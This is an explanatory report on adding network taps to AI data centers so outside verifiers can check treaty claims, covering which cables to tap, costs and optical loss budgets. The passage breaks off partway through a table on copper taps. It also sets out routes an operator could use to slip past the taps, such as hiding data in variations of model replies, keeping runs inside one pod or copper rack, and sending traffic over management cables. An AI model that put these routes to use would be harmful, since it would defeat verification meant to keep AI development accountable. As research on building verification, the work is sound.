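# Network Taps and Retrofits for Outside Monitoring of AI Data Centers: Security, Trade Secrets and Access

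## What outside monitoring of a data center is meant to show

Outside monitoring of an AI data center means that someone other than the site's owner checks what work its computers do. Governments are interested in it because a national law or treaty between rivals that governs AI has little force if nobody can tell who is complying. One way to monitor a site is to install network taps, devices that copy the traffic on a cable, or a short fingerprint of that traffic, for an outsider to examine. Adding taps to an existing data center is called a retrofit. Engineers have planned such retrofits in some detail but have barely begun them.

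### The site and its cables

An AI data center does two main kinds of work. Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model, until it performs well. Inference runs the finished model to answer requests.

An accelerator is the chip that does the arithmetic, such as an Nvidia GPU or a Google TPU. A server is a box that typically holds eight accelerators along with ordinary processors, memory and disks. Servers sit in a rack, a cabinet about the height of a person. A pod is a group of racks wired together as one computing unit, often with a few hundred accelerators, though some of Google's have thousands. A building holds many pods, and monitoring schemes are meant for sites with 100,000 accelerators or more.

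Three networks join these parts. The uplink connects the building to the outside world and carries requests in and replies out. The storage network links the servers to the disks that hold training data and saved copies of models. The network between accelerators carries intermediate results from chip to chip, because a large model does not fit on one chip and a training run has to keep thousands of chips synchronized. Engineers call traffic on the uplink "north-south" and traffic that stays inside the building "east-west".

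What a tap can prove depends on which cable the verifier taps. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) designed a tap for the uplink. It makes it hard to get the results of a secret job out of the building unnoticed, but they acknowledge that it does not directly stop an operator from running one. Taps on the internal networks would give more direct evidence of the calculation.

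As an everyday example, suppose a company has promised a regulator never to mail out a certain kind of document. The regulator isn't allowed to read the company's letters because they contain trade secrets, so the two agree to install a machine at the mail slot that turns every outgoing letter into a short number. The same letter always gives the same number, changing even a comma gives a different one, and nobody can work out the letter from the number. The regulator keeps the numbers and the company keeps copies of the letters. Months later, the regulator picks a number at random. The company must bring the matching letter to a locked reading room, where a checker both sides have accepted checks whether it is the forbidden kind and reports only yes or no. If the company substituted a harmless letter, its number would not match.

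In a data center, the company is the operator (many papers say "prover") and the regulator is the verifier. The machine at the slot is the tap, and the number is a hash. The reading room is an evaluation facility, an isolated set of computers that releases only the agreed result.

### The claims

The verifier needs a definite claim to check, and the proposals differ a good deal on which one.

- The site starts no training run above an agreed size without declaring it first. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* takes a rule of this kind between the United States and China as its test case.
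- The site does inference only. This heads the examples in Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, published by a hardware engineering firm that builds monitoring prototypes.
- Every model in service is on an approved list, and the safety testers examined the real model and not a decoy.
- Approved models do no forbidden work. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* gives domestic mass surveillance as an example.
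- Training goes ahead, but only with code and data that the parties agreed on beforehand.
- A stated share of a company's computing goes to AI research. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, wants companies to report such shares regularly and outside auditors to check them.

Some of these claims are much harder to check than others. The verifier can confirm that a particular reply came from an approved model by picking the reply and having someone run the model again. A person or a program has to read a conversation to judge whether it amounts to surveillance. To confirm that something did not happen, the verifier has to account for what every chip was doing at every hour.

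For that last kind of claim, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes "compute accounting", in which the operator keeps a register of what its chips did, lets the verifier test the entries, and shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a violation. As a rough example, a site with 100,000 accelerators has 72 million accelerator-hours in a 30-day month. The largest models of 2024 took about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024). If each accelerator performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about what an Nvidia H100 achieves in training, such a run needs roughly 7 million accelerator-hours. A tenth of the site's monthly accelerator-hours would therefore be enough for one run, while a hundredth would be too little,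 though better algorithms tend to reduce the amount needed over time.

The choice of claim also affects what the agreement permits. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, observes that people working on verification increasingly favor the inference-only claim, which would support a general pause on training. Checking that training stays within limits is arguably more demanding technically, but it would let some training continue. Lui worries that the field may put nearly all its technical and political effort into the easier claim.

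### Hidden sites

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates the verifier's questions into those about declared work and those about undeclared work. For declared work, the verifier asks whether the operator produced the models and outputs as it claims, and whether they have the properties that the rules require. For undeclared work, it asks whether known data centers have done anything beyond what the operator declared, and whether anyone has hidden data centers or scattered collections of chips. Taps can help with everything except hidden sites, because the verifier has to know where a cable is to tap it. Cankaya and colleagues' design does not cover hidden computing.

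Finding hidden data centers requires other methods. Wasil and colleagues list satellite and infrared images, electricity use, customs records, large payments and whistleblowers. They also note that a builder can evade detection by going underground, pumping waste heat into a lake, placing the site inside a power plant, or buying through shell companies. Scher and Thiergart would rather track the chips than search for the buildings, since few companies can make advanced accelerators and inspectors could follow the chips from the factory. They also prefer this approach because training can be spread over many sites. Several clusters of perhaps 5,000 chips each might jointly carry out a large run, and these smaller clusters are harder to find.

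Even with perfect taps on every declared site, a state could therefore still cheat elsewhere. But the taps can force it to cheat away from the declared sites, where most of the chips presumably are, and to use chips that it must also hide.

### Why retrofit

Building the monitoring into the accelerator would be neater but could take longer than adding devices outside the chip. Some current chips already have confidential computing, features that keep data encrypted even from the machine's owner and can verify which software is running. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes these features as useful but identifies two obstacles to adding new ones. Chipmakers such as Nvidia and Huawei might have to take part, and the new chips would then take several years to become a meaningful part of the world's supply. Devices outside the chip might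 take as little as several months of focused effort to design, build and deploy.

The other obstacle is trust, because nobody can check the whole structure of a finished leading-edge chip without destroying it. The operator's chip might report falsely to the verifier, and a chip that the verifier approved might be used to spy on the operator. Cankaya and colleagues mention altered doping in the silicon and swapped dies inside the package, neither of which a software update can repair. A tap is simpler and can be made with older manufacturing methods that both sides are able to inspect. Cankaya and colleagues also arrange the equipment so that no processor has to be trusted by both parties. Each side watches the other's devices through passive optical splitters, which are pieces of glass that divide a beam of light.

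Some researchers still favor proposals that start from new chips. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers suggested that manufacturers stop making accelerators capable of training and make inference-only chips instead, as two of them explained in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. That would affect future supply, while retrofits are meant for the accelerators already in service, which can still train.

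### The covert adversary

No one expects taps to make cheating physically impossible. The usual assumption is a weaker one, which the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell introduced under the name of the covert adversary: a party that will cheat, but only if it expects not to be caught. Such a party holds back when

*p* × *L* > *G*,

where *p* is the chance of detection, *L* the loss that follows from it and *G* the gain from cheating. If being caught costs ten times what cheating brings in, a detection chance just above 10% is enough.

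Repeated checks also make cheating harder to hide. A state that wants to remain a respected member of an agreement has to avoid detection every time, unlike an openly hostile attacker, who can fail many times and try again. A useful training run takes weeks, so even a weak check has many chances to catch it. Suppose a check has only a 5% chance of catching any one day's cheating. Over 60 days, the chance of at least one detection is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. This is why designers are willing to inspect small random samples and like to combine several imperfect methods.

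The sum assumes that each day's check is independent of the last, which overstates the chance of detection. An operator can build a replica of the monitoring equipment, rehearse against it in private and use only the tricks that work, and a trick that works one day will probably work the next. The loss *L* is also less certain than it looks, because a hash that fails to match may mean fraud, a software bug or a bit flipped by a cosmic ray. An operator that can always plead malfunction loses little when caught, but the agreement will not last long if the verifier treats every glitch as cheating. The parties therefore need an agreed procedure for finding the cause. War on the Rocks raises the possibility that a large enough lead in AI would be lasting and decisive. In that case, no realistic penalty would outweigh *G*, and the leader would have little reason to accept monitoring at all.

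### From proposal to prototype

Efforts to make claims about AI development checkable predate the taps. A 2020 report by a group from industry, universities and think tanks, which OpenAI summarized in *Improving verifiability in AI development*, described ten mechanisms, from outside audits to secure hardware. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart took up the narrower question of what states could verify about each other. They examined ways to locate chips, to confirm that known chips were not doing a large training run, and to confirm that safety tests examined the right model. They considered limits on the bandwidth between groups of chips especially promising. They were hopeful overall but said most of the methods first needed years of research.

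In July 2025, Baker and colleagues, most of them at the research institute RAND, published the scheme that later work tends to cite. It has six largely independent layers for overseeing projects that use thousands of chips for months.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip logs traces of its own activity for confidential analysis | Untrusted suppliers; insecure chips may need replacing |
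| Network taps | Jointly vetted devices intercept data between chips and compare it with declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chip |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar instruments estimate total use, and trusted computers rerun samples of declared work | Unsolved technical problems; needs separate trusted clusters |
| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations through protected channels | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
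| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Agencies use human, cyber and signals sources | Hard for third parties to confirm |

Baker and colleagues hold that any one layer could verify compliance alone if it were fully built. They also expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until research advances considerably, but that the layers that rely on people could start with little preparation. In the same month, Harack and colleagues sketched a system in which networking hardware hashes all traffic and a neutral data center checks the data behind the hashes. They judged that rules on data-center computation could not be verified at the time but could be after five years of serious effort.

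The 2026 designs develop that sketch into equipment specifications. Cankaya and colleagues specified their uplink gateway down to how it treats individual packet headers. A companion document, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, makes taps the default way to gather evidence and leaves a separate, isolated facility to evaluate it. Few people are involved. Cankaya reports in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that about 40 people attended what may have been the first workshop on the subject, convened by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit.

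Little hardware exists so far. The uplink gateway has run only as a Python simulation, at about 39 megabits per second, some 2,500 times slower than a single 100-gigabit link like those at the edge of a data center. Its designers point out that other engineers have built comparable packet-scrubbing devices that keep up with such links. Amodo is assembling a pilot that combines taps with recomputation on one rack of Nvidia H200s. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a testbed of H100 servers on which a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes both its successes and its failures. *Fides* is open-source software that imitates an inference-only tap. Its documentation includes Amodo's own grading of the engineering workstreams that the approach needs: four active, six not started, seven not on track and one uncertain.

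The newest measured results come from related methods. In November 2026, Kimpson (*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, 2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of one H200 and trained a detector to recognize permitted work. On the test day, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. The test used a small model and an operator who did not adapt to the detector. When Kimpson mixed a little training into the recordings used to set the alarm threshold, the detector completely missed one form of hidden training.

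The same month, Anthropic and academic partners released FlashProve, which produces a mathematical proof that a particular model wrote a particular reply. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports an overhead of about 72 times the normal work per GPU. The proof doesn't show what else the machines were doing that day, which is what taps and power meters are meant to show.

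As of early December 2026, nobody has published results from a tap retrofit in a working commercial AI data center. As a result, a treaty that paused training today would probably mean shutting data centers down and relying on inspectors and satellites, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, a survey by David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert. The survey adds that tools of this kind would let owners turn their data centers back on.

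## Choosing which cables to tap

The cheapest place to tap an AI data center is the uplink, and a tap there is enough to check some claims. Checking claims about training usually requires taps deeper in the building, where the cables carry far more data and some of the traffic runs over wiring that is very hard to tap.

### The reference site

Most published traffic and cost estimates describe one sort of site, which will serve as the example from here on. It has 200,000 H100-class GPUs in about 780 pods of 256 and costs about $9.3 billion, or roughly $12 million a pod. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, modeled it on Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, that Elon Musk's xAI began filling with GPUs in 2024.

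Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, a running estimate based on satellite images and company filings, puts the 200,000-GPU stage at $10.5 billion. Using that figure would lower every percentage below by about a tenth. The owner later added 30,000 newer B200 chips to the real Colossus 1, and in May 2026 Anthropic agreed to use the whole site. Colossus 2, also in Memphis, has the computing power of about 1.1 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. For a planner in late 2026, the reference site is therefore mid-sized, with slightly old wiring.

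The prices in this section are estimates for parts bought in volume. They exclude the costs of labor, downtime and guarding cables.

The wiring follows a common pattern. NVIDIA's reference design for H100 pods (2023) connects the 32 servers in a pod through four networks. Two are the storage and accelerator networks already described, and the other two are for management. The "in-band" management network carries users' requests, job control and internet traffic, and eventually reaches the uplink. The slower "out-of-band" network connects the maintenance ports of servers, switches and power strips.

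A tap on an internal network captures only traffic that reaches the tap's level or goes higher. A tap on the cables between pods, for example, does not record traffic between two servers in the same pod.

### The uplink

An uplink tap captures customers' requests and the replies, administrators' logins, training scripts and diagnostic reports. If the uplink is the only way in or out of the building, every instruction the operator sends to the accelerators and every result that comes back must cross it. Cankaya therefore argues that a perfect record of the uplink would make all other taps unnecessary.

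The traffic is surprisingly light. The estimate starts from speeds published by DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that has some of its servers read prompts and others write replies. At DeepSeek's ratio, 26 of a pod's 32 servers write, at 14,800 tokens a second each (a token is a word or a piece of one). That gives about 385,000 output tokens a second per pod. Chat services often send each token separately, wrapped in labels, so that one short word takes up about 250 bytes:

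385,000 × 250 bytes ≈ 96 MB/s ≈ 0.77 Gb/s per pod, or about 600 Gb/s for 780 pods.

The prompts add about 2%. Faster software would not raise the total by much. The SGLang Team's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism on 96 H100* (2025) reports 22,300 output tokens a second per server, which would bring the site's total to about 900 Gb/s. A more recent benchmark from vLLM, another open-source project for serving models, reached 2,200 tokens a second per H200 GPU, about a fifth above DeepSeek's rate.

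The sum leaves out traffic that matters more, including datasets coming in over the uplink, copies of models going out, and image generation, which produces more data than text. Cankaya had no figures for the real mix of traffic at the edge of an AI data center, so he multiplied the estimate by 100, to 60 Tb/s. Even at that rate, the parts list has only about 150 FPGAs (chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture) at $5,000 each and about 300 transceivers (modules that turn light into electrical signals and back) at $450 each. The total is $885,000, or about 0.01% of the cost of the site.

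The operator's disks for storing the data behind the hashes could easily cost more than the tap. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a site half the size of the reference site would produce 1.26 million terabytes of replies a year, and that the drives to hold them would cost about €22.5 million. Doubling that for the reference site gives about €45 million, around fifty times the price of the tap parts. The estimate is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes that every token is sent and stored in its own wrapper. Bundling the tokens would cut the figure by a factor of a hundred or more.

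A tap outside the gateway where encryption ends hashes encrypted data, so the operator must keep the keys as well. Cankaya and colleagues place their device just inside that gateway. They expect a large site to split the work among many smaller devices, perhaps one per pod.

A tap on the uplink doesn't observe the computation itself. To cheat, an operator has to send in an instruction, run the job and get a useful result out. Sending the instruction is easy because a prompt can contain anything. Getting the result out is harder, so whether the uplink tap is enough on its own depends mainly on how much data the operator could smuggle out. In the April version of their design, Cankaya and colleagues calculated that an operator could hide 40 megabits a second in the small random variations in model replies from a 200,000-GPU site, enough to move a one-terabyte model in under three days. This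 is a worst case because it assumes that every GPU is busy answering customers, which would leave none for the secret job.

Cankaya guesses that strict rules on what may leave a 100,000-GPU site could cut the hidden flow to around 100 bits a second. At that rate, the same model would take about 2,500 years to send out. But a ten-kilobyte answer to a research question would take 13 minutes, and a secretly trained model might never have to leave the site. Cankaya calls the size of this leak the most important unknown in judging whether uplink taps are enough.

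### The storage network

A storage tap records which datasets the servers read, which models they load, and when they save a checkpoint (a copy of a model partway through training). It will detect an undeclared model if the servers load it from the shared disks.

A tap on the storage cables misses work that needs nothing new from those disks. An approved model already in the accelerators' memory can answer undeclared requests without using storage. Servers also have their own drives. NVIDIA notes that text datasets generally fit in a server's local cache, so a tap may record only the first reading of a dataset.

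Storage traffic comes in bursts. The links of one pod can carry 25.6 Tb/s, but Cankaya assumes, from figures for DeepSeek's file system, that they average about 6% of that. If several pods share the same tap processors, the bursts even out, and the estimate allows about 3 Tb/s per pod, or twice the average. (Cankaya's text calls this "12% of the average", but the number only works as 12% of capacity.)

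Judging by NVIDIA's guidelines, a 3 Tb/s tap could hash all of a pod's storage traffic, as long as the operator doesn't run every storage link at full speed at once. At the most demanding level, the guidelines call for storage that delivers 125 GB/s of reads and 62 GB/s of writes per pod, about 1.5 Tb/s in total, or half the tap's capacity. Lockwood lists the same top figures for pods of the newer B200.

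Cankaya's cost figures for this network don't agree with each other. The main text gives 0.3–0.5% of the data center's cost, while an appendix gives 0.6–0.75% of the pod's price and says that this is before any transceivers need replacing. Adding up the listed parts settles most of it:

| Parts for one pod | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Three to six FPGAs | $15,000–30,000 |
| Optical receivers | $20,000–30,000 |
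| **Subtotal** | **$35,000–60,000 (0.3–0.5% of $12 million)** |
| 64 replacement transceivers at $585, if needed | about $37,000 |
| **Total with replacements** | **about $72,000–97,000 (0.6–0.8%)** |

The appendix's percentage makes sense only if it already includes the new transceivers. Many sites will need them because NVIDIA's parts list for H100 pods specifies multi-mode fiber, a cheaper short-range type that usually leaves too little light to share with a tap. The prudent budget would be the higher range, $57–76 million across the reference site, compared with less than $1 million at the uplink.

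### The network between accelerators

When many pods train one model, they constantly exchange gradients, the corrections each pod has calculated for the model's weights. A large secret training run must also exchange gradients, and a tap on the cables between pods can capture them directly. During inference, servers pass along partial results and the key-value cache, which holds what the model has computed from the conversation so far.

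Baker and colleagues consider individual chips very difficult to tap because their links to memory and neighboring chips run at terabytes a second over proprietary connections. Links between servers and further out carry around 100 GB/s and follow more open standards, but a tap further out records less of what happens. Cankaya's main estimate is for the links between pods.

Each pod has 256 of those links, one for every GPU, and each can carry 400 Gb/s in each direction. Together the links can carry 204.8 Tb/s, more than 250,000 times the pod's estimated uplink traffic. At full load, recording all of that traffic would fill a 28-terabyte hard drive about once a second.

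Nobody proposes storing all the traffic, but tapping only some of the links wouldn't work, because the operator could send secret traffic over the others. Cankaya proposes putting a passive splitter on every link but reading only one link at a time. An optical switch picks a link at random and passes its light to a single FPGA, which records short stretches of the traffic. The operator can't predict which link will be read next, and the splitters add no delay.

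If the verifier samples 0.01% of the traffic, the FPGA has to handle only about 20 Gb/s. The optical switch costs an estimated $10,000–15,000 and the FPGA $5,000. With the remaining fittings, Cankaya puts the total at about $25,000 per pod, or 0.2% of the pod's price, and roughly $20 million for the reference site. Faster links would probably need amplifiers, which could add thousands of dollars per pod.

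Even a 0.01% sample captures a lot of data because the volumes are so large. A pod that spent one hour at full traffic on a secret run would leave about nine terabytes of that run in the sample. Recognizing the run is harder, and the verifier needs the contents of the traffic to do it. Scher and Thiergart doubt that the pattern of traffic inside a server or pod can separate training from inference, because both spread a model over many chips in similar ways.

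Cankaya proposes that the operator label every transfer with its job, layer and training step. A checker could then rerun that part of the declared job and compare the result with the numbers in the transfer. A block of gradients is effectively unique, so a secret run under a false label should fail the comparison. The tap would probably have to store the sampled blocks whole rather than as hashes, because a rerun that differs even in the last decimal place produces a different hash. The audit would decide how many samples to check. Proving from tapped traffic that a cluster ran only the declared code is a larger task, which Baker and colleagues treat as unsolved.

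Also tapping the optical links inside a pod raises the estimate to as much as 1.5% of the site's cost, mainly because more transceivers need replacing. An operator who orders suitable optics when building the site would pay about 0.1% extra for them, compared with about 1% for a full replacement later.

### Blind spots

By the earlier estimate, one of the largest training runs of 2024 took about 7 million H100-hours. A single pod of 256 H100s would need about three years to do the same run. To finish in 90 days, the operator would need about 3,200 GPUs, or 13 pods, which would have to exchange gradients over tapped links. So the operator of the reference site couldn't hide a run of that size from the taps by keeping it inside one pod, but could hide smaller jobs that way, such as further training that gives an existing model a new skill.

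#### Racks wired in copper

NVIDIA's newer racks connect 72 GPUs with copper cables. Passive splitters work only on light, so tapping the copper would require modified hardware and the cooperation of its makers. According to a design guide reproduced by Manuals.plus, each of the rack's 18 trays has four 400 Gb/s links to other racks, for a total of 3.6 terabytes a second in each direction. The copper inside the rack carries 130 terabytes a second.

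These racks are already common. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) identifies the newer chips at Colossus 1 as this type, and by Epoch AI's figures they supply more than a quarter of the site's computing power. By the same figures, one B200 has the computing power of about 2.5 H100s, so a 72-GPU rack would still need more than four years for the yardstick run. For now, copper mostly hides inference and small training jobs, but that may not last. Cankaya expects that the NVL576, a much larger rack on NVIDIA's roadmap, could by itself train what counted as a frontier model in early 2026.

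#### TPU pods

Google wires its TPUs into pods of more than 9,000 chips. Taps between these pods could miss a whole frontier training run, because the run could stay inside one pod. If each TPU were only as fast as an H100, one pod could complete the yardstick run in about a month. The optical links inside the pods are also unusually hard to tap. Unless someone develops a tap that works on those links, the verifier would have to rely on the uplink and storage taps at such a site.

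#### Training across several sites

One site may handle only part of a training run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that, if trends held, the largest training run two years later could use about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, more than twelve times as many as the reference site has. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe Google as the master of training across data centers. Scher and Thiergart point out that a single operator can always split a large job into smaller ones that look harmless, so the size of a job at one site is weak evidence of the size of the whole job.

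The sites do have to exchange their results over the uplink. For example, the gradients for a model with a trillion weights take up roughly two terabytes at two bytes each, which a 600 Gb/s uplink could send in under half a minute. An uplink tap would hash this traffic like any other, and the operator would then have to explain it. But a verifier with records from only one site sees only part of the run, and an undeclared partner site may look like an ordinary customer. The records from all the sites need to go to the same place.

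#### Management cables

The in-band network gives each server two 100 Gb/s links, or about 6.4 Tb/s per pod in each direction. That is a sixteenth of what the accelerator links can carry, so using it in their place would slow a training run but not necessarily stop it. If the only uplink tap is at the edge of the building, it would miss gradients sent from pod to pod over these cables. Tapping the in-band network at each pod would capture them.

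Cankaya's diagram omits the out-of-band network, which runs at only 1 Gb/s per machine. This network would matter most if it had its own connection to the outside, so an inspector should check for one before accepting that the uplink taps cover everything.

### Matching taps to claims

The uplink is the natural cable to tap first. Cankaya suggests adding storage taps over the following months, or within a year, and taps between accelerators over several years. One reason for the delay is the supply of optical switches. Sampling takes one switch per pod, so the reference site would need about 780. World production was about 10,000 in 2023, and one forecast puts it at just over 50,000 a year by 2029. Covering the 15 million H100-equivalents that Cankaya takes as the current world stock would require about 58,600 switches. Cankaya puts the worldwide total at 390,600 and gives the same 15 million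 as its basis, but that total fits the 100 million H100-equivalents expected by 2027.

The table below lists claims a verifier might want to check and the minimum that would provide useful evidence for each. The percentages are estimates of the cost of tap parts as a share of the reference site's cost, excluding the disks that store the record. Sampling between accelerators is assumed to happen at the links between pods, without new transceivers there.

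| Claim | Taps needed | Estimated parts cost | What could still get past |
|---|---|---|---|
| No undeclared training run above a set size | Uplink, storage and accelerator links | 0.5–1% | A run inside one TPU pod or a very large copper rack; a run shared with an unmonitored site |
| Inference only | Uplink, storage and accelerator links | 0.5–1% | Small training jobs inside one pod |
| Every model in service is approved and properly tested | Uplink and storage | 0.3–0.8% | A model already on a server's own drives |
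| Approved models do no forbidden work | Uplink | 0.01% | Requests that start inside the building |
| Training uses only agreed code and data | Uplink, storage and accelerator links | 0.5–1% | Data that the servers generate themselves or already hold |
| A stated share of computing goes to AI research | Uplink, storage and accelerator links, plus power meters or another count of chip time | 0.5–1%, plus the meters | Research labeled as customer work; chips that are busy but send little traffic |

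## Fitting taps to working links

Two data centers built to the same reference design can have different transceivers, fiber and numbers of connectors. Any of these can determine whether a link keeps working once someone taps it, so installers have to survey the actual cables first.

### The survey

For each link, the surveyors record where it starts and ends, the fiber type, the transceiver model, the number of connectors and the strength of the light arriving at each end. They also need to know what traffic the link carries. Cankaya warns that AI data centers have no standard layout. Some keep accelerator, storage and management traffic on separate cables, while others mix them on shared switches. On a mixed network, the switch settings determine which cable the traffic takes, and the operator can change them at any time. Separate cables are easier to tap and give the verifier firmer evidence.

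Each pod at the reference site has 256 links to other pods and 64 storage links, for a site total of about 250,000. If a crew needed half an hour to fit and test each tap, tapping every link would take 60 crews a year. Tapping the uplink, which has a few hundred transceivers at most, would take days.

### Passive and active taps

A passive tap is a glass splitter that sends part of the light to a second fiber for the monitor. It needs no power, adds no noticeable delay and can't alter the traffic, but it leaves less light for the live link. An active tap receives the signal and sends out a fresh copy at full strength, but it needs power, delays the traffic and cuts the link if it breaks.

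Active taps suit the uplink because a model typically takes 10 to 100 milliseconds to produce each token, so users won't notice a small extra delay. An active tap can also rewrite and re-time traffic to suppress hidden messages. Passive taps suit the internal networks, where accelerators wait for each other's results and any delay slows the whole job.

### How much light a live link can spare

Engineers measure lost light in decibels (dB). If a fraction *f* of the light gets through a component, its loss is

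−10 × log₁₀(*f*) dB.

A component that passes half the light has a loss of 3 dB, and one that passes a tenth has a loss of 10 dB. The losses along a link add up.

A 90/10 splitter passes 90% of the light to the live link and 10% to the monitor. Its live-side loss is 0.46 dB in theory. Cankaya allows another 0.2 dB for imperfections and 0.1 dB for two fusion splices, where an installer cuts the fiber and welds the splitter in, for a total of about 0.76 dB. The same calculation gives 0.52 dB for a 95/5 splitter.

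The Ethernet standard for a common kind of 400 Gb/s link allows up to 3.0 dB of total loss between transmitter and receiver over distances up to 500 meters. The table applies that limit to a 100-meter single-mode link with four connectors, the number in NVIDIA's reference cabling.

| | No tap | 90/10 splitter | 95/5 splitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiber, at 0.4 dB per km | 0.04 dB | 0.04 dB | 0.04 dB |
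| Four connectors, at 0.35 dB each | 1.40 dB | 1.40 dB | 1.40 dB |
| Splitter and splices | none | 0.76 dB | 0.52 dB |
| **Total loss** | **1.44 dB** | **2.20 dB** | **1.96 dB** |
| **Left of the permitted 3.0 dB** | **1.56 dB** | **0.80 dB** | **1.04 dB** |
| Light reaching the live receiver | 72% | 60% | 64% |
| Light reaching the monitor | none | 9% | 5% |

Both splitters fit within the loss limit, but with little to spare. Cankaya describes them as feasible on this kind of link in his summary, yet he classes 0.5 to 1.5 dB of spare loss as marginal. If the connectors reflect too much light back, the limit falls to 2.7 dB and the 90/10 splitter leaves only 0.5 dB. Removing two of the connectors would recover 0.7 dB.

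How the installer attaches the splitter matters almost as much as the split ratio. A plug-in splitter that adds two connectors loses 0.7 dB in them, compared with 0.1 dB in two splices. The connectors would leave the 90/10 link with 0.2 dB to spare. Off-the-shelf taps can lose more. NEOX Networks' *PacketRaven Network TAP* lists a loss of about 2 dB on the live side for a 70/30 split, which is more than this link can spare. Corning's *Optical Tap Module Connectivity Solutions for Network Monitoring* (2023) describes splitters built into the patching modules where cables meet, which could reduce the number of added connectors if the module replaces an existing one.

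Newer links send twice as much data down each lane (a single stream of light pulses), but their standard allows no more loss. *Baseline proposals for 200G/L PMD 500 m and 2 km objectives* (Welch, Ingham and colleagues, 2023), submitted to the standards committee, the IEEE P802.3dj Task Force, proposes limits of 3 dB for 500-meter links and 4 dB for 2-kilometer links. It sets "additional insertion loss allowed" at zero, so the combined loss from a splitter and the connectors has to stay within those limits. A 2025 draft from the task force still allowed 4 dB for one of the 2-kilometer types. As of September 2026, the standard was in its final ballots, according to Network World's *The race to 1.6T*, and manufacturers were already shipping products built to the draft. A planner should check the final text, but has no reason to expect it to allow extra loss for taps.

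Transceivers rated for 2 kilometers could help on short links. They would leave the 90/10 link with 1.8 dB instead of 0.8 dB, but the operator would have to replace the modules at both ends.

### Enough light for the monitor

The less light a splitter takes from the live link, the less the monitor receives. Engineers measure optical power in dBm, or decibels relative to one milliwatt, so 0 dBm is one milliwatt and −10 dBm is a tenth of that. A typical 400 Gb/s transmitter launches between 0 and +3 dBm per lane. The monitor gets between −10.3 and −7.3 dBm after a 90/10 splitter and its splices, and between −13.3 and −10.3 dBm after a 95/5 splitter.

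The best simple light sensor that Cankaya found for this speed needs at least −9.7 dBm. With a 90/10 splitter, it would work on a bright transmitter but narrowly fail on a dim one, and with a 95/5 splitter it would always fail. An avalanche photodiode, a more sensitive detector that multiplies the current the light produces, works down to about −12.1 dBm in transceivers already on sale. That is enough for any 90/10 tap and for the brighter half of 95/5 taps.

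These figures leave out the optical switch that the sampling design needs between the splitters and the receiver to read one link at a time. Every optical switch loses some light, so the 95/5 splitter may need an amplifier even with the better detector.

Faster lanes make this much harder. At 200 Gb/s per lane, the best simple sensor Cankaya found needs −4.8 dBm, so the light from a 90/10 tap would be 2.5 to 5.5 dB too weak. He considers amplification necessary at that speed. Bismuth-doped fiber could amplify light at the right wavelength, but it is bulkier and more expensive than a better detector.

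The number of fibers is another unsolved detail. Many of these links use DR4 transceivers, which spread the data over four parallel fibers in each direction. One splitter per link, as in Cankaya's parts list, would capture only a quarter of the data in one direction. More splitters would cost little, but the optical switch would have to select several fibers at once. FR4 transceivers avoid this by sending four colors of light down one fiber, though the monitor would have to separate the colors. They also have the higher 4 dB limit.

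### Multimode fiber and Google's two-way fiber

The link in the example uses single-mode fiber, whose core is about 9 micrometers wide, so light can take only one path through it. Multimode fiber has a core of about 50 micrometers and works with cheaper lasers, but light takes many paths through it, which spreads out the pulses. Data centers therefore use it for short links, often inside a pod.

The loss permitted on multimode links has shrunk as speeds have risen. CommScope's *Designing for fiber TAPs* lists limits of 2.6 dB for 10 Gb/s Ethernet, 1.9 dB for 40 Gb/s and 1.5 dB for 100 Gb/s. A 50-meter multimode link with four connectors loses about 1.55 dB before a tap is added, which already exceeds the 100 Gb/s limit. Under a 1.9 dB limit, the same link has 0.35 dB left, less than a 95/5 splitter needs. With only two connectors, the splitter would fit with about 0.5 dB to spare.

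The monitor would still receive too little light, because no suitable amplifier exists for the wavelength multimode links use. Corning's assurance that its splitters cause no extra bit errors on multimode fiber is about the quality of the split, not the amount of light left. For most multimode links, the realistic choices are to replace the transceivers and fiber with single-mode ones, to install active taps, or to leave the link untapped and tap further out.

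The links in Google's TPU pods have little light to spare for a splitter. Most fiber links use a separate fiber for each direction, but Google sends both directions down one fiber at the same wavelength. A circulator at each end separates incoming from outgoing light but loses a good deal of it, and the optical switches that connect the pod lose much of the rest. Google could change to ordinary two-fiber links, but each would then occupy twice as many ports on those switches. Faster transceivers might later solve this by carrying the same data over half as many links.

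### Copper

At the newest speeds, an electrical signal can lose up to 45 dB in a copper cable, leaving about 1/30,000 of its power. The receiving chip needs heavy processing to recover the data, and a tap would too. Cankaya describes two ways to build one.

| | Change the switch chip | Add a retimer |
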